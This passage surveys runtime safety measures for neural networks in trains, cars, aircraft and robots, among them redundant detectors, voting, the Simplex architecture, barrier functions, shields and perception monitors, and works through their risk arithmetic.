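*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes a detector that combines a neural network with a conventional program, for freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour with no staff on board. The dangerous failure is to report a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, and concludes from published error rates that a single neural network can't meet it.

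1. Two channels watch the track, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply.
2. One channel uses a neural network. The other uses conventional image processing without any machine learning.
3. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both do, it uses the shorter distance.
4. If the channels disagree for longer, the voter also reports an error to the train's control system.

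The conventional channel is meant to make the errors independent, because it isn't trained and so can't have learned the same mistakes. Gleirscher and colleagues would also accept two differently trained networks if a test showed that their errors were independent. They call the design 2-out-of-2 because both channels must agree that the track is clear.

In their main example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The hazard rate is then

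(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from these inputs, but both figures are hundreds of times above the limit. The researchers therefore combine three such modules, each with different networks and image-processing software. The train brakes as soon as the modules no longer agree, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all three miss it:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

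This is about 300 times better than the limit, but multiplying six miss rates of 4% is correct only if all six channels fail independently. To stay within the limit, all six may miss the same obstacle no more than about once in 830,000 encounters. If just 1% of each channel's misses were common to all six, the rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times too high. The networks in the digit and skin experiments shared far more than 1% of their errors.

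A conventional program may share fewer errors with a network than another network would. But all six channels use cameras, and a dark object at night can be hard for any method to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues expect fog or snow to be less of a problem, because at least one channel should detect that its image is useless and stop the train. They also mention that adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) could lower the hazard rate further. Given the evidence on shared errors, these sensors seem more valuable than a third pair of cameras.

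Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by finding the pixels on which each channel bases its answer and testing whether the two patterns are statistically related. They report no result. The test is also indirect, because two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and two that rely on different pixels can still miss the same obstacle.

Counting joint misses would be more convincing. Testing one module on 10,000 different obstacles would show whether the number of joint misses is near the predicted 16 or several times larger. Supporting the required rate for all six channels with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

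Certification would also need a different standard, because under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. The researchers would use ANSI/UL 4600 instead, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training.

The hazard rate also leaves out needless stops. If each of the six channels raised a false alarm once every 100 hours, and the alarms never coincided, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

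### Voting on lists of objects

Voting is easy in the train because both channels compute the answer to the same simple question. Two detectors in a car may produce lists of different lengths, where each entry has a type, a position and a confidence score. The system has to work out which entries refer to the same object before it can vote.

A common way to match detections is to divide the area where two detectors' boxes overlap in the image by the total area the boxes cover. If the result is at least 0.5 and both detectors name the same type of object, the two detections count as one. Suppose two detectors see the same pedestrian and draw boxes 40 pixels wide and equally tall, but one box is 15 pixels further to the right. The overlap is 25 pixels wide and the total is 55, which gives 0.45, so the system counts two pedestrians. With a car 120 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.78 and the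 boxes match.

After grouping the entries, the voter can keep an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. Nagao and Machida compared these rules using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when detectors miss objects or raise false alarms. They started with YOLOv8n and added four other detectors one at a time.

| Number of detectors | Any | At least half | All |
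|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

The best detector in the group scored 0.588 alone, so four detectors with the best rule gained very little over it. The fifth was the weakest, and adding it lowered the score under every rule. The score combines missed objects and false alarms, but a brake designer must consider them separately. Keeping every object that any detector reports avoids the most misses, even where another rule has a higher score.

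Nagao and Machida also gave a single detector images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres from the centre of the car. The score fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five, even under the most generous rule. The same object appeared in different places in the cameras' images, and the test counted only positions in the central image as correct. A practical system would first convert the boxes to positions on the road, so it would depend on the calibration of every camera.

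Another solution is to vote on a simpler question. For emergency braking, it doesn't matter whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, so the system can reduce each list to the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. If one channel gives 41 metres and the other 43, the voter uses 41. This also lets the voter compare a neural network's output with that of a radar that can't classify the objects it detects. But an object must still be in at least one list, and a wrong estimate of the car's path can remove it from both.

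### What to do when channels disagree

When the channels disagree, the train's voter treats the track as blocked at once, because a delay in braking would reduce the distance left to stop. It reports a fault only if the disagreement lasts, because healthy channels often recognise an approaching object at slightly different moments.

The attack-rating system of McDonnell and colleagues also takes the more cautious answer, using the more severe rating when its two methods disagree. Averaging the two ratings had left 4.8% of all cases, including normal traffic, rated too low, and using the more severe one reduced this to 2.2%. Sending some doubtful cases to a human reviewer reduced it further to 1.7%, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. The complete system gave the exact rating in 73.6% of cases, compared with 80.8% for averaging, because it rated more harmless cases too high. Both methods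 agreed in about 91% of the remaining cases that were rated too low, so no rule that reacts only to disagreement could have caught them.

Sometimes neither answer is safer than the other. If one network commands a left turn around an obstacle and the other commands a right turn, the average of the two commands would take the car straight into it. The voter should then reject both commands and let another part of the system slow the car or take over the steering.

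## Can a simple verified controller keep an unverified neural controller safe?

When nobody can show that a neural network's steering or braking commands are safe, another controller has to be ready to take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed an arrangement for this in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture, so that engineers could try out new control software on running equipment. It has three parts:

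- The main controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and may do nothing more than brake.
- The switching logic selects, in every control cycle, which controller's command goes to the actuators.

In Simplex, engineers have to verify the backup controller and the switching logic, but not the main controller. The safety argument therefore stays the same when they use a neural network as the main controller or retrain it. A Monitor-Actuator compares a command with its effect, while Simplex checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the next command.

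### The last moment to switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switching logic therefore has to keep the car in a recoverable state, one from which the backup can still prevent a crash.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define these states precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state *s* after command *a*, and let β(s) be the backup's command in state *s*. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and meets the condition

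if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

Once the system is in R, the backup can keep it there indefinitely. The logic must switch to the backup whenever the main controller's command *a* would take the system to a state f(s, a) outside R. A system that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves R, whatever the main controller does.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. But the main controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the logic can intervene only once every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the following happens before the backup can act:

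1. The car travels another 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 m.
2. Its speed rises to 10.3 m/s.
3. Its braking distance grows to 10.3²/(2 × 5) = 10.609 m.

The logic must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 11.6 m away. For speed *v*, cycle time *T*, greatest acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the switching distance is

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

A rule that checked only the present state would let the car continue when it is 10.1 m from the obstacle, because it could still stop within 10 m. If the main controller then accelerated for one cycle, the car would hit the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s, even with the backup braking as hard as it can.

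The logic can wait slightly longer if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. If the main controller commands a constant speed, the car travels 1 m in the next cycle and needs 10 m to stop, so the logic can allow the command at any distance above 11 m.

### Ways to compute the limit

The recoverable region has a simple formula for a car braking in a straight line, but not for most systems. For those, engineers have three main ways to find a usable limit.

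One way is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a number calculated from the system's state that keeps falling while the backup is in control, much as a swing loses energy until it hangs still. If every state with a value below 1 is safe, the backup will keep the system in that region, because leaving would require the value to rise. The check during operation is then very fast, but the region is often smaller than necessary. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a weight on a spring must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function guarantees safety in an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. The backup could also recover from some states outside the ellipse, but the function can't be used to identify them.

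Another way is to simulate the backup during operation. In every cycle, the computer applies the main controller's command to a model of the system and then simulates the backup until the model reaches a known safe state, such as standstill. This recovers much of the region that the ellipse leaves out, and engineers don't have to describe the whole region in advance. But prediction errors grow with the length of the recovery. The simulation also checks only separate points in time, so it can miss a brief violation between them.

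Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach, given limits on measurement errors and disturbances. For a car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², it would include the longer stopping distance at 4 m/s². The calculation can be fast when the equations are simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that it took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for a simulation of seven robots with 28 variables. They doubted that an existing reachability tool could handle their simulation of 15 aircraft, which has 240 variables and much more complicated equations.

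### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

When a command is only slightly too fast, a control barrier function allows a milder response than full braking. It measures the remaining safety margin, and the computer changes each command just enough to stop the margin from shrinking too quickly.

For the car, the margin *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). The rule is that *h* may shrink by at most α·h per second, where the engineer chooses α. Since *h* changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), the commanded acceleration *a* must satisfy

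a ≤ αbh/v − b

The table shows the highest acceleration this permits at 10 m/s. A negative value means that the car has to brake.

| Distance to the obstacle | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 3 m/s² (no effect) | No effect |
| 20 m | 0 | No effect |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² | No effect |
| 12 m | −4 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A larger α makes the computer intervene closer to the limit and more sharply. The formula assumes that the computer corrects the command continuously, so a real car with a 0.1-second cycle needs extra margin. The margin must also depend on speed, because a command to accelerate does not immediately change how fast the distance shrinks. With a margin based on distance alone, the computer would have nothing to correct.

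When there are several commands and limits, the computer looks for the permitted combination of commands closest to the main controller's output. There may be no such combination, for example if one limit requires braking and another forbids it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller for this case too.

A shield does a similar job for systems with a finite number of states and actions. Suppose a warehouse robot moves between squares on a grid. Engineers can work out in advance which moves are safe from each square, and the shield replaces any other move with a safe one. For a car, engineers would first have to divide its speeds and positions into a finite number of steps, without losing any difference that matters for safety.

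Each method depends on a model of the plant, which is what control engineers call the physical system under control.

| Method | What it must assume about the plant |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | The equations are simple enough to analyse in advance and accurate throughout the region |
| Simulating the backup | The model is accurate for the whole recovery and runs fast enough |
| Reachability analysis | The engineers know limits for all disturbances and measurement errors |
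| Control barrier function | The equations correctly describe how a command changes the margin, and some permitted command always exists |
| Shield | A finite set of states and actions represents the plant faithfully |

Developers can also use a shield while they train the network, but if the shield replaces unrecoverable commands without penalizing them, the network may come to depend on it completely. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the backup's command replaced every unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own command, which received a large penalty, and the backup then ended the run safely. The finished networks were tested without further training from 1,000 starting positions. With either of two learning algorithms, the networks trained on replacements gave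 an unrecoverable command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. Training on replacements had never given a bad score to an unrecoverable command.

### Switching back and retraining

In the original Simplex architecture, once the backup took over, the main controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. This is safe, but a delivery robot that stops permanently at the first obstacle can't finish its deliveries. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to return control to the neural network automatically and to retrain it while the backup is running.

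In one test, a neural network drives a simulated rover to a target between 12 obstacles, with a verified controller as backup. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s, and it brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, it needs 0.2 m to stop, and the designers added 0.21 m for safety and for gaps between the sensors. The backup takes over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle at top speed. It stops the rover, turns it and drives it in a safe direction. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so that the backup doesn't have to take over again immediately.

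Whenever the backup was in control, the network kept calculating commands but did not carry them out. A simulation predicted the result of each command, and the training program heavily penalized those that would have triggered a switch. The backup took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 trips, long enough for about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the network without a backup on 1,000 trips, counting a trip as failed as soon as the network gave an unrecoverable command.

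| Result in 1,000 trips | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Gave an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less. The retraining was probably more efficient because it concentrated on situations where the network had made mistakes. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, and the improved network would still have needed the backup in almost 1% of trips.

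Another test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The backup can only switch the pump off, so it has to act before blood sugar falls too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. The backup had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

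The backup protects the patient only from low blood sugar, because switching off the pump can't correct a level that is too high. The guarantee also depends on a model of the patient's body, which is harder to measure than a rover's brakes.

Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a retrained network normally has to be validated again. Simplex avoids this for the hazards that the backup covers, because the switching logic still checks every command from the new network. For any other hazard, the retrained network has to be validated as if it were new.

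### A backup that nobody has verified

A verified backup can be hard to build for a complicated system such as a group of aircraft on crossing courses. Mehmood and colleagues therefore verify each plan during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture always keeps a complete safe plan in memory. In each cycle, it works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
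2. The backup proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state that will stay safe, such as standstill.
3. The switching logic simulates the plan and checks every step.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
5. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe or arrives late, the system continues with the old one, which has already passed the check. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing an accident, as long as the system starts with a safe plan and the check is correct.

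Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters. The aircraft started on a large circle, and the main controller flew each one straight towards the opposite side. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The researchers compared these networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

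| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the aircraft took much longer detours when the networks ran alone. So online checks can make a system less cautious as well as safer, because they intervene only when a particular plan would fail.

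The result for 15 aircraft is only half a foot above the limit. That margin was enough because the check used the same equations as the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft would deviate from those equations, so the designers would need a larger margin or reachability analysis.

Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor core simulating 15 aircraft could check only about 7 seconds of flight. Checking longer plans would need several cores or faster software. A late check would delay the aircraft by keeping them on the old plan, but it would not be dangerous.

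### Tests on a real pendulum and rover

Simulations can't show whether a backup takes over in time on real hardware. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested two machines that used a hypervisor to separate the neural network from the backup, as Biondi and colleagues had proposed.

The first machine was a pendulum that a motor balanced upright. The network had only 769 parameters, and the backup was a conventional controller. A Lyapunov function gave an instability index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup was guaranteed to recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard and the network made the disturbance worse, the backup rebalanced the pendulum.

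The switching logic used only the current state, although the theory requires predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues omitted this step to save computing time, arguing that the true recoverable region was much larger than their estimate. The omission caused no failures in their experiments. They also simulated states at the edge of the estimated region with the model's values changed by 5%, and the backup recovered from every state they tried. These results are good evidence for one pendulum, but they don't provide the guarantee that makes Simplex attractive.

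The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. Other cycles could take longer, so a late command was quite possible. The logic therefore also checked whether the network's command was new, and could use the backup if it was not.

The second machine was a rover with a lidar, which drove along a corridor about two metres wide. Its backup limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, to 1 m/s when it was nearer, and to zero when it was very near. After a stop, a person had to let the network continue. The researchers tried three dangerous situations:

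- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at about 3 m/s, its top speed. The backup stopped it in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The backup ordered a stop within the lidar's 0.1-second cycle.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, but the backup slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor.

The researchers found the limits by trial because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They would have to repeat the trials on a different floor. They made the safety zones at the sides smaller than the one in front because larger side zones would have stopped the rover needlessly in the narrow corridor. The test at top speed therefore supports the protection in front but provides little evidence about protection at the sides.

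### A guard for fighter pilots

The best-known Simplex-like system in service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from human pilots' errors. It has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain in its digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

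In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked "do no harm" first among the requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

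Auto GCAS is a simple backup that can save an aircraft without diagnosing why the main controller failed, but this doesn't show that it could make an unverified neural pilot safe. The recovery doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when its nose points too steeply into the airflow. The designers rely on the human pilot in these situations, so Auto GCAS would not correct a neural network's errors there.

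A network might also need the backup much more often. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. If this means it works in 98% of emergencies, an aircraft whose network caused one emergency every 100 hours would still crash about once every 5,000 hours.

### Caution, model error and chattering

The main practical objection to Simplex is that a safe limit can be too cautious to be useful. In the braking example, the switching distance of 11.6 m assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If they deliver only 4 m/s² on a damp road, the car hits the obstacle at up to 4.6 m/s. To allow for 2.5 m/s² on a very wet road, the designer has to set the switching distance to 22.2 m, almost twice as far, and most interventions at that distance are unnecessary on a dry road.

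Better measurements reduce this conflict. If the car can estimate the grip of the road, it can use a shorter distance when the road is dry, but the safety argument then depends on that estimate. It also depends on the measured position of the obstacle. Even a correct calculation can fail if no sensor has detected the obstacle.

Chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, is easier to prevent. Suppose the car in the example is 11.5 m from the obstacle, and the main controller always commands acceleration. The backup brakes for 0.2 seconds, after which the car is just outside the new switching distance. The main controller accelerates for 0.1 seconds, and the backup has to brake again. Repeated switching wears out the brakes and annoys the passengers. Separate limits for switching to the backup and back again, as in the rover and pendulum experiments, prevent chattering but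 keep the backup in control for longer. A control barrier function also avoids it, because its corrections change gradually.

The hardest objection to answer is that some tasks have no simple backup. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. These work well as long as there is enough fuel and nothing is in the way.

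When several hazards occur at once, each may need a different backup. For example, an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may fly into another aircraft. Dealing with the most urgent hazard first keeps the backups simple but may break another limit. A single backup that considers all the hazards can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. If it becomes as complicated as the main controller, Simplex loses its main advantage. Black-Box Simplex can help because it doesn't require anyone to verify the backup in advance, but the backup still has to find a safe plan, and the system needs one before it starts.

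### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a robot's movements. It is a good candidate to put behind a guard because it can attempt tasks that nobody has tested it on.

*VLSA* (2025) places a layer with control barrier functions between such a model and the robot. The layer corrects movements that would cause a collision and leaves the model unchanged. *SafeVLA*, also from 2025, builds safety limits into the training instead. This may teach the model to avoid harm that is hard to express as a distance, but it provides no independent check if the training fails. The two methods could work together, since a better-trained model would need fewer corrections.

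A barrier function suits collision avoidance because engineers know the shape of a robot arm and how quickly it can stop. It is much less clear how to write one for an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", where the robot might produce a poisonous gas by mixing two cleaning products. No limit on speed or distance would prevent this. Even for collisions, the guard needs the position of a person's hand, and if another neural network supplies it, the guard's guarantee depends on that network's accuracy.

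## Can the errors of a learned perception or estimation function be caught at run time?

Checking a learned perception function is harder than guarding a learned controller. In the Simplex architecture, the switching logic can reject a command to accelerate when its input shows an obstacle 11 metres away. If a neural network supplies that distance and misses the obstacle, the switching logic will accept the command, and the backup controller will not take over, even if it has been perfectly verified. A monitor for perception therefore needs another source of information about the world.

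Sometimes the physical process provides a measurement that can reveal a learned function's errors. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on a neural network that controlled the ink supply in a newspaper press. A monitor compared the predicted result with the measured one, and a conventional controller took over when the two differed too much. A car has no such measurement to reveal, before a collision, that its camera system has missed a pedestrian.

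Engineers have tried three substitutes: checks that an output is physically plausible, statistical estimates of how far to trust it, and a second detector with proven limits.

### Plausibility checks on a battery estimate

The neural network in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* estimates a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may then keep charging a full battery. Overcharging can release gas into the passenger compartment. In extreme cases it causes thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it.

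The proposed monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Suppose a cell is full at 4.2 volts, but the network estimates its charge at 40%. If the monitor measures 4.2 volts, it can stop the charging without knowing the exact charge.

This check is much weaker in the middle of the range, where the voltage of many lithium-ion cells changes little with charge. The voltage also drops whenever the motor draws current. An estimate of 60% for a battery at 45% might therefore fit the measured voltage quite well. The study considers four typical ways sensors fail, and the estimator can fail in the same ways.

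| Failure of the estimate | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 130% | A range check |
| Stuck at a plausible value | 70% throughout a long drive | The current drawn, or eventually the voltage |
| Constant offset | Always 15 points too low | The voltage, but only near full or empty |
| Oscillation | Jumps between 50% and 70% every second | A limit on how fast the charge can change |

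The researchers also tested how faulty inputs affect the network by fixing one bit at a time at 0 or 1 in the stored readings and comparing the resulting estimates with those from correct data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates and temperature faults the smallest, although bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most. The size of an input fault is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the estimate.

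A fault can also stay hidden for a long time. The program scales all readings to between 0 and 1. If one particular bit is stuck at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, but a reading of 0.8 doesn't change because that bit is already 1. In the voltage data, this fault had no effect until the charge had fallen below about 44%, so a test with a full battery would have missed it.

If the monitor and the network use the same faulty voltage reading, the monitor may accept a dangerous estimate. The study leaves evaluating the monitor to future work. Its data also cover only discharge cycles, whereas overcharging happens while the car is plugged in. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the estimator needs a monitor, but they don't show how well this one would work.

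Camera systems have fewer physical limits to check. A program can reject a detection of a pedestrian who is 10 metres tall or a car that jumps 50 metres between two images, but these checks can't catch a pedestrian the network fails to detect.

### How a supervisor scores an input

In this field, a supervisor is a component that estimates whether a neural network's answer can be trusted. It gives each input an anomaly score, and the system rejects the answer if the score is above a threshold.

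The simplest kind uses the network's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier calculates a number *z* for each class and converts these numbers into values that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest of these values. Suppose a network distinguishes cars, pedestrians and cyclists. If its last layer gives 4, 1 and 0, the values are about 94%, 5% and 2%, and the anomaly score is 0.06. If it gives 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest value is 51% and the score is 0.49. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the first answer and reject the second. But the values add up to 100% even for a picture of a fallen tree, so the network may classify the tree as a cyclist with a very high value.

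Other supervisors use different information:

- **An ensemble** treats disagreement among its networks as uncertainty, which reveals only the errors they don't share.
- **An autoencoder** is a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. An image that fits what it has learned badly gets a high score.
- **An activation monitor** looks for unusual values inside the network. According to one study that Henriksson and colleagues cite, each network may need its own supervisor of this kind.

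EASA distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that activation monitors fill a gap in the third kind, which has had the least attention. An image of a runway can look normal and produce a confident position estimate even though the network has not detected the features it usually relies on. The paper proposes discarding the estimate in that case.

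Henriksson and colleagues proposed seven measures as a common way to compare supervisors and demonstrated them on two examples. In one, a softmax supervisor monitored a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and the unfamiliar images came from another collection. A randomly chosen unfamiliar image had a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one about 86% of the time. But when the threshold was set to reject 5% of the familiar images, the supervisor caught only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. It had to reject about 77% of all images to restore the network's original accuracy. Some of the images with the lowest anomaly scores were misclassified, so no threshold could have removed every error.

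In the other example, an autoencoder trained on simulated images of a sunny motorway perfectly separated such images from images of fog and of city streets. This was an easier task because fog and city streets change the whole picture, whereas a pedestrian in an unusual costume may change only a few hundred pixels. The autoencoder also had no perception network to supervise, so the test couldn't show whether the rejected images would have caused errors.

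An autoencoder that supervises a neural network is itself a neural network, which Henriksson and colleagues call a catch-22. If one learned component supervises another, they ask, "has anything been gained from a safety perspective?" They leave the question open because independently built redundant components are an established safety technique. The answer depends on how often the supervisor fails on the same images as the network it supervises.

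### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ in kind from the training data, which aren't necessarily the inputs that the network gets wrong. The photograph classifier in the first example was right on 91.9% of familiar test images, so it was wrong on about 810 of 10,000. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would have accepted all 810. The unfamiliar collection included animals and vehicles that the network might have classified correctly, but the evaluation counted every answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong.

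Suppose a car's camera takes 10,000 images, and 100 of them are unfamiliar. The network's results might be as follows.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,801 | 99 |
| Unfamiliar image | 60 | 40 |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar images. This catches 40 of the 139 errors (29%), but the other 60 alarms are needless because the function is right on those images.

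In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the network's wrong answers it rejects. They call the inputs on which a network fails "out of model scope". In their experiments, very good results on unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on such images did not identify the best error detector. Removing erroneous samples from the monitors' training data improved them.

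*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition, under which a good monitor rejects an input *x* when the network's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x), and accepts it otherwise. The paper notes that even the training data usually contain images that the trained network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also deals with aircraft landing, describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. The term "out of model scope" is not yet settled, because the 2026 study of internal representations uses it for inputs that fail to activate the necessary features, whether or not the answer is wrong.

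The definition based on errors is the right one for evaluating a monitor, but a monitor can't apply it directly during operation because it would need to know the correct answer. Out-of-distribution detection is still useful for indicating when the car has left the conditions in which the manufacturer tested it.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, and the network is wrong on one in 1,000. The monitor detects 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct answers. In an hour, this gives the following results:

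- The network processes 36,000 images and is wrong on 36.
- The monitor catches 32.4 of these errors and misses 3.6.
- It also raises about 360 false alarms.

If *p* is the network's error rate, *d* the monitor's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is justified is

P(error given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here it is 8%, or about one alarm in 12. A car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly every 10 seconds.

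The missed errors are also too frequent. Even if only one in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 0.0036 dangerous errors an hour, 360,000 times the limit for ASIL D. A detection rate of 90% reduces undetected errors by a factor of ten, which is useful but far from enough for an ASIL D function.

A supervisor that performed like the one in the softmax example would do much worse. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If all 36 errors were on unfamiliar images, it would miss about 26 of them.

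Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. With independent false alarms, three in a row would happen only about once every 28 hours.

A mild response makes false alarms more tolerable. The car might increase its distance from the vehicle ahead when the monitor raises an alarm, and brake hard only if another sensor confirms an obstacle.

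### A second detector with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a neural driving system with a simple lidar program whose limits can be calculated. The researchers reviewed official reports on four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the vehicle's system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring that person.

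The safety program needs an obstacle's position but not its type. The obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath. If the program underestimates the distance, the car brakes too early, so the researchers set a strict limit only on overestimates, of 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance.

The program, called Depth Clustering, separates obstacles from the road as follows:

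1. The lidar sends out a stack of laser beams at fixed angles and measures the distance to the point where each one hits something.
2. The program calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points.
3. On a flat road, the slope is 0°. On an upright surface, it is 90°.
4. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the program marks the start of an obstacle.

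When two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in at most two steps. At least one of those steps must be 45° or more, so the program can't miss the obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) uses this geometry to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the program to always detect it.

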